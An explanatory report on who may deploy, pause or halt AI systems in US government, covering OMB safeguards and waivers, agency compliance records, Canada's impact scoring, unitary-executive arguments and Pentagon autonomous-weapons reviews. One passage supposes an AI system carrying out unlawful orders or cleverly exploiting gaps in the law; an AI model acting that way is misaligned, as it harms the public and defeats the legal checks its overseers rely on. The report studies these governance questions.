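# Who Holds Authority to Deploy, Pause or Halt Powerful AI Systems in Government

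## What it takes to deploy, pause or halt a government AI system

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as sorting benefit claims, screening travellers, translating documents and planning military operations. Authority over such a system is the power to decide whether officials may use it, on what terms, and when they must stop. In the United States, Congress, the President, agency heads, security officials, suppliers and judges each hold part of that authority, and they can disagree.

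Deploying a system means putting it into operational use, as distinct from developing, buying or testing it. A pause stops that use temporarily and leaves a way to resume it. A halt ends the use unless someone makes a new decision to resume it.

US agencies outside the Defense Department and the intelligence services reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the rise came from changes in what agencies counted. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects. Most of the 3,600 uses were still in pilots or earlier stages, and agencies had already retired roughly 9 per cent.

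### A fraud model from research to suspension

Suppose a federal agency pays a disability benefit to two million people and loses money to false claims. Its managers want a model that scores every claim for likely fraud and sends high-scoring claims to investigators, who can withhold payment while they investigate. This example is invented, but Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud between 2013 and 2015, according to The Star's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans* (2025).

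Analysts first train a prototype on old claims whose outcomes the agency already knows. Nobody's payment depends on the result, so the analysts need little more than a manager's consent and operating money from Congress. The manager can end the project by reassigning them. They can then try the model on live claims in a pilot, a trial of limited size and length, once the agency's chief AI officer certifies the pilot. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, sets the rules for AI in civilian agencies, and its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires every agency to have a chief AI officer.

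The agency then decides to buy a commercial model instead of finishing its own. A contracting officer has to sign for the agency, and a supplier has to agree. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires the agency to bring together officials with different expertise and test the products on offer as far as practicable. The contract terms determine how much control the agency has later. OMB encourages agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or go back to the old version if the new one fails. These terms are optional, so a contracting officer in a hurry can leave them out, and the benefits staff may discover the gap a year later. Either side can still walk away before signing, but whether a supplier can limit or stop the government's use afterward is harder to settle, as the Pentagon's dispute with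 the AI company Anthropic showed.

The model needs an authorisation to operate, a security approval for the information system, before anyone can switch it on. An authorising official must sign it. NIST, the federal institute for technical standards, defines this person as a senior official who can take responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. The official may rely on paperwork that another organisation has already produced for the same product, so a model that one department has cleared can reach the next one faster, though someone there must still explicitly accept the risk. The official mainly considers whether an intruder could read the claims or tamper with the scores, and leaves the question of whether the model accuses the right people mostly to a different review.

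The agency needs a second signature for that review, from the person who accepts the risk of this particular use. OMB presumes that detecting benefit fraud is "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for the agency's decisions. Agency staff must therefore test the model, write an impact assessment and show it to a colleague who took no part in the development. The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing. All these people work for the agency, as the administration intended. The White House promised in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that accountability for AI would mirror the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval. Claimants, judges and legislators have no role in this process before the AI is first used.

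Eight months later the supplier offers a new version, and a programme manager, pleased with the results so far, proposes that a high score should stop payment automatically, without an investigator reviewing the case first. OMB calls a change this large a "significant modification", meaning that it alters the system's impact so much that earlier tests and documents would mislead people. The term covers changes of purpose as well as software, and the agency's impact assessment must set out how staff will reassess the model afterwards. But the agency makes the first judgement about whether a change is significant, and the supplier's engineers may regard the new version as routine maintenance.

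Then investigators notice that the new version flags people who have recently moved house. The programme manager can stop using the scores that afternoon, and the agency head can order it. The authorising official can withdraw the security approval. OMB's rules make nearly the same distinction between a pause and a halt. An agency must have a plan to take a badly performing high-impact system out of use until it complies again, and must give the system up if the risks can't be properly mitigated.

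People outside the agency have slower ways to stop the system. The President can order the agency to stop using it. A claimant can sue, and a judge who finds the use unlawful can forbid it. Congress can change the law or cut off funding. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers may be able to shut off the service, if the contract allows. They all have to find out about the problem first, and the investigators knew before anyone else.

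### Permitting, paying, operating and stopping

People often confuse the powers to permit, fund, operate and stop the fraud model. Permission comes first from the statute under which the agency pays the benefit, and then from the officials who signed the approvals. Congress funds the model through a separate law. The benefits staff operate it, but the supplier shares control if the model runs on its servers. Almost anyone in the chain can stop the model, and so can a court, though a court cannot fund or run it.

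Holding one of these powers does not guarantee holding the others. A department with money for an AI programme may lack legal permission for a particular use. A supplier with the technical means to cut off a service may have promised not to. Starting the fraud model required several people to agree, while stopping it required only one. This protects claimants less than it appears to, because each official who could stop the model answers to a superior who may want it running.

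Scholars also dispute how specific the permission has to be. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that allocating benefits is an act of governing, and that agencies routinely use AI systems to do it without authorisation from a legislature. An agency lawyer would answer that a duty to pay only valid claims lets the agency choose its tools, and that Congress did not vote on its use of spreadsheets either. That answer is convincing when a model ranks files for a person to read, but much less so when the model itself withholds payments, because the decision has then moved from a person to the model.

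### Statutes, orders and money

A bill becomes a statute, or law, when both houses of Congress pass it and the President signs it. If the President vetoes it, two-thirds of each house must vote to override the veto. Congress therefore usually needs far more than a majority to stop a system the President favours. In May 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand led 20 Senate Democrats in proposing to repeal WISeR, a Trump administration experiment that uses AI to approve or deny claims in six states under Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reported that they chose a resolution under the Congressional Review Act, a statute that lets a simple majority of each house cancel an agency's rule, although the President can veto the resolution.

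An executive order is the President's written instruction to agencies. It needs no vote, but it must rest on a power that a statute or the Constitution gives the President, and the next President can revoke it in a day. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI contained over 100 requirements for agencies. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and by April OMB had replaced its two Biden-era memoranda on using and buying AI, according to *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. GAO counted 94 current AI requirements with government-wide reach as of July 2025, across statutes, orders and guidance. How long each one lasts depends heavily on its source, since a President needs Congress to repeal a statute.

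Congress authorises programmes and funds them separately. An authorising statute creates or permits a programme, while an appropriation lets an agency spend public money for a stated purpose and period. For the fraud model, the authorising statute set up the disability benefit, and the appropriation funds the agency's staff and computers. Congress can pass either without the other, which may leave a lawful programme with no money, or money for a purpose that another law restricts. An act's title is a poor guide to its contents. For example, Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020, which concerns how agencies use AI, as part of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021.

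### The President with, without and against Congress

When a President and Congress disagree about who may decide, American lawyers usually start from the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure case. During the Korean War, President Truman took control of the country's steel mills by executive order to keep them producing through a labour dispute. The Court ruled that he had acted unconstitutionally because neither Congress nor the Constitution gave him that authority, according to the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that became more influential than the Court's.

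Jackson reasoned that the President's power depends on what Congress has done. It is greatest when the President acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress, and anyone challenging such an action faces a heavy burden. If Congress had told the disability agency to use automated fraud checks, a presidential order to deploy the model would have this level of authority.

Where Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, the President can rely only on the office's own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which both branches may have authority or nobody is sure which of them does. The President's power is weakest when he or she acts against the will of Congress, and the President can then win only if the Constitution puts the matter outside Congress's control. Truman was in that position because Congress had already provided other ways to get what the government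 needed and he had used none of them. A President who kept the fraud model running after Congress had banned it would be in the same position.

Jackson admitted that the grouping was somewhat over-simplified. With AI, the main difficulty is deciding which group a case belongs to, because lawyers on both sides can argue about what an old statute implies for a new tool. Military systems are even harder to classify, because Jackson would have given the President the widest latitude to command forces against the outside world, but he also stressed that Congress alone controls the money for those forces and may make rules for them.

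In a parliamentary system, ministers run the executive and parliament can dismiss them, so a majority that objects to an AI system can remove the minister responsible as well as change the law. Jackson pointed to wartime Britain, where Parliament gave ministers exceptional powers and continued to supervise how they used them. Dismissal is less of a threat to a government with a loyal majority.

### When nobody acts

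Who wins a dispute over an AI system often depends on what happens if nobody acts. The fraud model stays off until several officials sign off on its first use, but after that it keeps running until somebody objects. OMB advises agencies to set retirement criteria for AI systems where practicable, but it sets no date when officials must decide again whether to use the model.

Rule-makers can set an expiry date for either a restriction or a permission, with different effects. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which covers purchases of language models, expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise. If the director does nothing, the restriction ends and the models stay in use. When a permission expires, the activity ought to stop, though it may not stop soon. The surveillance authority in Section 702 of the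 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress repeatedly deadlocked over renewing it. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), observers still expected intelligence agencies to continue under existing certifications through March 2027.

A default prohibition makes a use unlawful until a named body permits it. If that body were Congress, deadlock would keep the fraud model off, whereas today deadlock leaves it on. Jackson saw the same effect in constitutional law, where congressional inertia may "enable, if not invite" a President to act alone. But a default prohibition can deny claimants a useful system merely because legislators ran out of time.

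### Why general-purpose models strain the old arrangements

The approvals that the fraud model went through suit a tool with one job, but a large language model can write, summarise, classify and follow instructions. If the agency buys one to draft letters, a claims examiner can also ask it which of fifty files look suspicious. The agency would then be using AI to detect fraud without a new purchase or security approval. OMB sensibly attaches its safeguards to each use, but officials then have to notice a new use and classify it, and the classification can be open to interpretation. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, took the view that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*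 (2026).

Approvals also go out of date faster. A supplier can update a model on its own servers after officials have tested it, and the agency may notice only slightly different answers. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, explains in his essay in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that President Trump addressed this for national security systems in a June 2026 memorandum. It demanded that no company disable or materially modify a system in the field without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen finds that a deeper question is still open, which is whether the AI company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what such a system may do. A benefits agency has to rely on its own contract because the memorandum's demand applies to national security systems.

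The old arrangements also depended on people who might refuse. If an agency head told two hundred examiners to look for fraud among the government's critics, some would object, resign or call a journalist. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe argues that this reluctance does much to restrain the executive branch, because soldiers and civil servants owe an independent duty to the law and lack many of the President's legal protections. Engineers could build an AI system that obeys every instruction and can't be deterred by prosecution or disgrace. O'Keefe grants that employees are sometimes wicked too, but the harm one employee can do is limited, and a single AI system might eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy.

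Whether an AI system carries out an unlawful order depends largely on how its supplier builds it. A model that reliably declined such orders might be a better check than a frightened employee. O'Keefe has argued for designing systems this way, but warns that a clever system could still exploit gaps in the law. In the invented agency, an engineer's choice months earlier would then determine whether the order to go after critics succeeded, and the two hundred examiners might never have heard of that choice.

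## Presidential orders and agency approval of civilian AI

Executive branch officials wrote nearly every AI rule that the hypothetical fraud model had to satisfy, and they can rewrite those rules without a vote in Congress. They have done so once, after the presidency changed hands in January 2025.

### From Biden's order to Trump's memorandum

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set goals for agencies. Five months later, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned part of the order into working rules in its memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), which required minimum safeguards for AI that affected the public's rights or safety.

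President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, but the safeguards stayed in force for about ten more weeks because they were in OMB's memorandum, M-24-10. On 3 April OMB rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with M-25-21, under which the fraud model's managers needed a tested system and a signed impact assessment.

Trump's OMB kept much of the old structure. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) lists chief AI officers, procurement reforms and inventories of AI uses among the parts that remain. Many of the safeguards also remain in revised form, but that is because OMB chose to keep them, and it changed what it wanted to. It narrowed the test for which systems need safeguards and gave chief AI officers a new role as "change agents and AI advocates", in the words of a White House fact sheet quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk.

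A safeguard in an executive order or an OMB memorandum lasts only until a President or budget director decides to remove it. Congress has made a few requirements more durable by putting them in statute. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to issue a memorandum of this kind, and agencies must publish plans for complying with it every two years until 2036. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires yearly inventories of AI use cases. But Congress left most details of the safeguards to OMB, and agencies sometimes ignore even their statutory duties. The Small Business Administration, for example, did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

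OMB also wrote that M-25-21 creates no rights or obligations for the public. If an agency ignored the memo, a claimant would need to sue under some other law.

### Which systems count as high-impact

M-25-21 applies to civilian agencies, including independent regulators. It does not cover national security systems, which fall under President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from its safeguards.

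Within that scope, the safeguards apply only to high-impact AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to jobs, housing, credit and government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. OMB lists fifteen kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including detecting benefit fraud, identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients and screening job applicants.

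An agency official can rebut the presumption that an AI use is high-impact by notifying the chief AI officer in writing that the use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can overrule that judgement at any time but does not have to approve it first. FedScoop reported that agencies' 2025 inventories contained 110 uses that agencies had presumed high-impact and then decided were not.

Many of those decisions depended on the words "principal basis". The Biden test, which asked whether AI controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, was easier to meet. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, called the new definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden policies, argued that officials could much more easily say whether AI was part of a decision. That is true, but her test would also cover a tool that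 translates one letter in a thick file, and an agency that must test and document every use may do both badly.

Under the narrower test, agencies still reported 445 high-impact uses in their 2025 inventories, according to Brookings, compared with 351 in the equivalent Biden categories a year earlier. Their share of all reported uses fell from 16.5 to 12.3 per cent, partly because NASA added hundreds of research entries. Among the systems that Brookings could match across both years, 175 kept the stricter label, 32 lost it and eight gained it. The 32 include nine Justice Department systems for law enforcement, and the downgraded uses include machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

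MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* explains that, under the Office of Personnel Management's August 2026 advice on hiring, human review does not automatically take an AI use out of the high-impact category. The classification depends on how the official conducts the review. If an AI system summarises an applicant's qualifications, but the official independently reads the application and decides on that basis, the personnel office generally treats the use as not high-impact. If the official merely ratifies the summary, the safeguards for high-impact uses apply.

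This distinction is sensible but hard to enforce. The same advice asks agencies to cut the average time to hire to 80 days, and an official who rereads every application in full will not save much time. An official who skims will leave nearly the same records as one who reads closely, and the agency has to classify the use before it knows which of these its officials will do.

### Safeguards, waivers and the duty to stop

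OMB sets seven minimum practices for high-impact systems. They include the testing and impact assessment that the fraud model needed before launch. The tests must resemble real use, and the assessment must cover the system's purpose, data, cost and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model may send it queries and study the outputs instead.

Once the fraud model is running, its managers must monitor it for errors and changes, train the investigators who read its scores, and keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. Claimants must be able to get a timely human review and appeal a bad outcome, and users and the public must have a way to send feedback. OMB qualifies the last two duties with "when appropriate" and "where appropriate", so an agency may decide that a particular group of claimants needs no new appeal.

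OMB wants the official who signs for the remaining risk to be at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to pick someone who is accountable for the programme's results. For the fraud model, this would probably be a senior benefits manager. Such a manager knows the programme well, but also has targets for cutting fraud and may have asked for the model.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact systems met the minimum practices. If a system did not comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" the AI function. Certified pilots are exempt if people can opt in or out where possible. OMB still expects agencies to apply the minimum practices to these pilots where practicable.

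The other way to keep a non-compliant system running lawfully is a waiver. Only the chief AI officer can grant one, after consulting other officials, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. The officer must assess the risks of the specific system and explain in writing why meeting a requirement would either increase overall risks to people's safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground might cover an emergency warning system that would be offline during months of testing. The second is much looser, since an agency with a large backlog can describe almost any delay as an impediment.

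A waiver has no fixed end date, but the chief AI officer must certify every year that it remains valid and can revoke it at any time. The officer must report each grant or revocation to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days, with the scope, reasons and evidence. The agency must also publish a summary, or state publicly that it has no waivers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) includes waivers in annual reporting. OMB therefore learns of a waiver after the agency has granted it, and M-25-21 does not require OMB's consent.

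The chief AI officer has an awkward combination of duties, which are to advocate for AI on the White House's behalf and to decide when a safeguard can be waived. An officer who takes waiver decisions seriously has real power because no subordinate can grant a waiver instead, though an agency head who dislikes those decisions can appoint someone else.

### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies' compliance plans were due in September 2025 and the next general round is due in 2027, so the evidence about 2026 comes from inventories, audits and agencies' answers to reporters. FedScoop could find only about 20 of the 2025 plans.

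Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A blank field can mean that the agency didn't do the work or didn't record it. Several agencies then revised their entries around the April deadline. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters compared old and new inventories and asked 28 agencies what they had done.

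| Agency | What it did around 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, without giving a number |
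| NASA | Said it had removed non-compliant uses; listed one high-impact use whose independent review was incomplete |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; still had one deployed high-impact use that did not meet every requirement |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory when FedScoop reported |

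That makes five identifiable withdrawals and three relabellings, plus whatever Labor and NASA removed. Some of the relabelling may be correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails at a national laboratory probably should not need an appeals process. The missing departments matter more, because they include those that police people. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph a person and match the image against a database.

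Waivers were even rarer. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, where the chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not classify the tool as high-impact, so by its own classification the tool did not need a waiver. The Veterans Affairs inspector general's office, which runs its own AI, stated in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) that it had no waivers as of November 2025.

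Audits suggest that some agencies kept AI systems running while the required paperwork was incomplete, so the small number of waivers is not evidence that agencies complied. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) reports that auditors picked eight uses that looked likely to be high-impact and found that the department had not performed or documented the reviews needed to classify them. Of the department's 82 operational uses, 73 had gone into operation without the security authorisation that departmental rules require. The auditors chose the eight uses by judgement, so that finding cannot be generalised to the whole inventory, but the security figure covers every operational use in it.

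The Agriculture auditors attributed the failures to the department prioritising the introduction of AI over controlling it. They recommended four improvements to procedures but did not recommend switching anything off. The department accepted the recommendations, with target dates running to the end of December 2026.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a similar problem. Its inspector general examined five high-impact models that help the agency select its workload. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments that predated M-25-21, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Staff said they had checked the quality of the data, but four of the five models had no records of testing. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. The agreement covered systems "currently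 deployed", according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Under M-25-21, the agency was supposed to stop using any that did not comply.

Even complete paperwork would not ensure adequate oversight. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Veterans Affairs inspector general studied the chat tools the department had given clinical staff and found that weak oversight created "risks for patient safety", FedScoop reported. The department later produced one of the fuller AI inventories.

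The widest stoppage in these records came from a change of leadership and had little to do with safeguards. The Small Business Administration told GAO that by March 2025, before M-25-21 was issued, all 21 AI uses on its internal 2024 list had been decommissioned or paused, or had never been deployed. It had paused uses to check them against the new President's executive orders and to allow for the priorities of new technology chiefs.

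Agencies can also give themselves more discretion over AI. Homeland Security's revised AI directive lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The list bars staff from relying solely on AI to arrest or search someone or to deny a government benefit. The officer must document the reasons and cannot waive a law or a government-wide policy, so OMB's minimum practices still apply to the systems they cover. But the directive also applies to intelligence and national security systems, which M-25-21's safeguards do not cover. The National Archives is stricter and allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", as the National Law Review noted.

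### Canada grades the system before choosing who approves it

Canada's federal government also leaves approval to the executive, but it requires more senior approval for riskier systems. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before putting a system into production. The department must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change.

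The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, from little impact (level 1) to very high impact (level 4). Systems at levels 2, 3 and 4 must go through peer review, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025).

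An early draft of the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* tied approval to the same scale. A level 1 system needed no special approval, while levels 2 and 3 went to a government-wide architecture board. A level 4 system needed the architecture board's approval and specific authority from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out later amendments, so the offices that approve systems today may differ from those in the draft.

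If the fraud model scored at level 4 under that design, the benefits manager could not accept the risk alone. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would have to approve it. OMB places the equivalent decision closer to the programme, on the theory that the people closest to the work will judge it best and fastest.

A numerical score also leaves less room for argument than the phrase "principal basis", and early publication lets outsiders object before the system starts. But the score is only as reliable as the answers used to calculate it, and Canadian departments select their own peer reviewers. The Canadian government could still approve a system without a vote in Parliament.

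### The case for a single chief

There are serious arguments for the American arrangement, and the most practical is speed. Federal budgeting begins about a year and a half before the money becomes available, and Brookings points out that a pilot may be obsolete before an agency can expand it. Technologists whom Brookings interviewed said that White House directives under both Biden and Trump had given them cover to try new things in cautious agencies. Each additional body that must consent adds delay. A President can also stop the use of an AI product quickly by sending one instruction to every civilian agency, as President Trump did when he ordered them to stop using Anthropic's products.

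When the executive alone decides, voters also know whom to hold responsible for a mistake. If a legislature, a regulator and an outside panel all approve the fraud model and it then wrongly cuts off ten thousand people, each can blame the others.

There is also a democratic argument that civil servants are not elected, so a President who campaigned on faster benefits or stricter fraud checks has some claim to see the bureaucracy deliver them. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) and *Seila Law* (2020), two cases about the President's power over officials, stressing in both that the whole nation chooses the President.

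These arguments are strongest for ordinary tools and for emergencies. They are weaker for a system that can take away someone's income, because a few months' delay usually does less harm than a bad launch, and the Agriculture audit shows what an agency may skip when it hurries. Accountability to voters also requires that voters can find out what AI the government is running. They often could not, because so many safeguard entries were incomplete and five major departments were late with their updates.

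### Rozenshtein's warning about complete control

Lawyers call the fullest version of this argument the unitary executive theory. It holds that because the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in one President, the President must control everyone who exercises that power. Most of the court disputes have been about whether the President can fire officials. The Supreme Court upheld a broad power to do so in 1926, made large exceptions for independent agencies within a decade, and by 2020 had moved back towards broad presidential power.

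*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that practical limits on a President's control of the executive branch have always mattered more than legal ones. No President can follow what nearly three million employees are doing, and staff can delay an instruction, misread it or never learn what the President wanted. Harry Truman joked that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to obedience, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen.

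AI could remove that limit in stages, starting with monitoring. According to Rozenshtein, the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. It later used AI to assess whether employees' descriptions of their week showed work critical to their agency's mission. Rozenshtein infers that such software could also look for dissent in every message on a government system.

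The next stage is to train a model on the President's speeches, orders and social media posts, and then use it to check each draft memo and agenda. Rozenshtein estimates that even a diligent President can attend to only 20 or 30 major issues. The model would supply a presidential view on all the others, down to wetlands permits and organic food labelling. Aides could periodically check a sample of its answers with the President and correct it. Unlike O'Keefe's obedient AI workforce, which carries out the orders it receives, Rozenshtein's model would fill in orders that the President never gave.

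Parts of this prediction have become practice since the lecture. FedScoop reported that in April 2026 Eric Ueland, the budget office's deputy director for management, suggested using AI to read executive orders and policy memos so that agencies' work stays in line with "presidential direction and presidential intent". The Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, already listed two tools that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with the President's orders against diversity programmes. These tools check compliance with written orders, which is very different from guessing what a President thinks about wetlands. Checking compliance is a legitimate part of management, but it may be hard to say when it becomes guessing the President's views.

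A supporter of the unitary executive could welcome a bureaucracy that follows the President's wishes in millions of small decisions as more democratic, because the whole country elects the President. Rozenshtein argues that the theory leads to this result, and thinks this should make its supporters reconsider. The slowness, professional independence and expert dissent inside agencies may, in Rozenshtein's view, help prevent tyranny. They can also frustrate a lawful policy that voters chose. Rozenshtein does not want to keep AI out of government, where it could speed up services and reduce bias.

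The democratic defence is also weak because a prediction of what the President would want is not a decision by the President. A model trained on campaign speeches would often produce only a guess about an obscure permit, and an official who followed it could claim presidential backing that nobody had given. Much of the control might then pass to the unelected aides who choose the training data and decide which answers to check. Voters would have trouble telling the aides' choices from the President's.

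M-25-21 offers little protection against this use of AI. An official who reads each flagged grant before cancelling it could reasonably conclude that the tool is not a principal basis for the decision and so needs none of the seven safeguards. If the Administration for Children and Families wanted to run every staff memo through such a tool, the officials approving it would work under the President whose wishes the tool enforces.

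## Approval of autonomous weapons and other military AI

The Pentagon has a separate approval procedure for weapons, which OMB's safeguards for civilian AI do not cover. For many autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09, requires three very senior officials to agree before the military develops them, and three to agree again before troops use them. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

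### Which weapons need senior review

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Suppose the Army wants an armed drone that circles over a battlefield and dives onto tanks. If the operator selects one enemy formation and the drone pursues only the tanks in it, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if its software tracks the tanks, ranks them and times the strike. If the operator tells the drone to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because under the directive a type of tank does not count as a selected target. The hardware could be identical, and a drone that offers both modes counts as autonomous.

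Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. So are three kinds of autonomous weapon, as these invented examples show.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only the tank formation its operator chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Drone that attacks any tank of a given model in an area | Yes | It selects its own targets |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones swarming a staffed base | No | It defends an installation with people in it by hitting equipment |
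| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking an uncrewed boat on operations | No | It defends an uncrewed vessel by hitting equipment |
| Microwave beam that disables the electronics of enemy drones | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| The base gun again, reset to fire on people near the fence | Yes | The exemption covers equipment only |

The defensive exemptions make practical sense, since a crew may have only seconds to stop a swarm. The classification is less reliable, because the armed service that wants a weapon first judges whether it needs senior review. As in civilian agencies, the people who classify a project may also want it to go ahead. Purchasing rules are supposed to make the service document any exemption it relies on. A working group with members from the policy, legal, testing and AI offices can advise on whether a weapon needs senior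 review, but only if the service asks.

### Three signatures, twice

The first review comes before formal development, which for a major programme starts at a standard purchasing checkpoint called Milestone B. Three officials must approve: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-ranking military officer. The second review comes before fielding, the directive's term for making a weapon available for operational use. For this review, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the other two officials must approve again.

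The tank-hunting drone stays out of service if any of the three officials who must approve it refuses or never answers. Prohibition is therefore the default, but executive officials wrote this rule for themselves and can change it. A commander cannot avoid the second review, which is required before fielding, by calling the drone a prototype, because any operational use counts as fielding.

At the first review, the officials must verify that the drone will finish its attack within the time and area its operator intended, and will break off or request instructions if it cannot. They also check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, whether the Army has a realistic plan for testing, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second review, they need evidence from tests that assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including an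 enemy's attempts to defeat it, and showed that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators need training and clear procedures for switching the drone's functions on and off, and the Army needs a way to monitor changes in the drone's surroundings, data and use.

Both reviews depend on whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard has lacked a clear definition (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Some flexibility is reasonable, since a gun that stops missiles at sea needs different supervision from a drone that hunts vehicles near a town. But it also lets the officials decide what the standard means in each case, and the directive does not require them to publish their reasons.

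Requiring three signatures prevents a single office that favors a weapon from approving it alone. It is a much weaker check on a Secretary or President who wants the weapon, because the under secretaries work for the Secretary and the President can dismiss any of the three. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) notes that some lawmakers regard recent firings of top military leaders as politically motivated. If they are right, a Vice Chairman has to weigh the risk of being fired for refusing.

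### New versions and urgent waivers

An approval also covers later versions of a weapon, unless changes in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. The service must then go through both reviews again. A service that adds autonomy to an ordinary weapon also needs the reviews, unless an exemption applies. Commanders must not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption, so the officer at the base could not simply reset the gun to fire on people.

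These rules are hard to apply to software that changes constantly. The directive requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". In a war, engineers might retrain the drone every week as the enemy changes its camouflage. Each update could be minor, yet the thirtieth version could behave very differently from the one the officials saw. Because the directive uses the approved version as the point of comparison, gradual change should eventually trigger a review, but only if the Army tracks how much the software has changed in total since approval.

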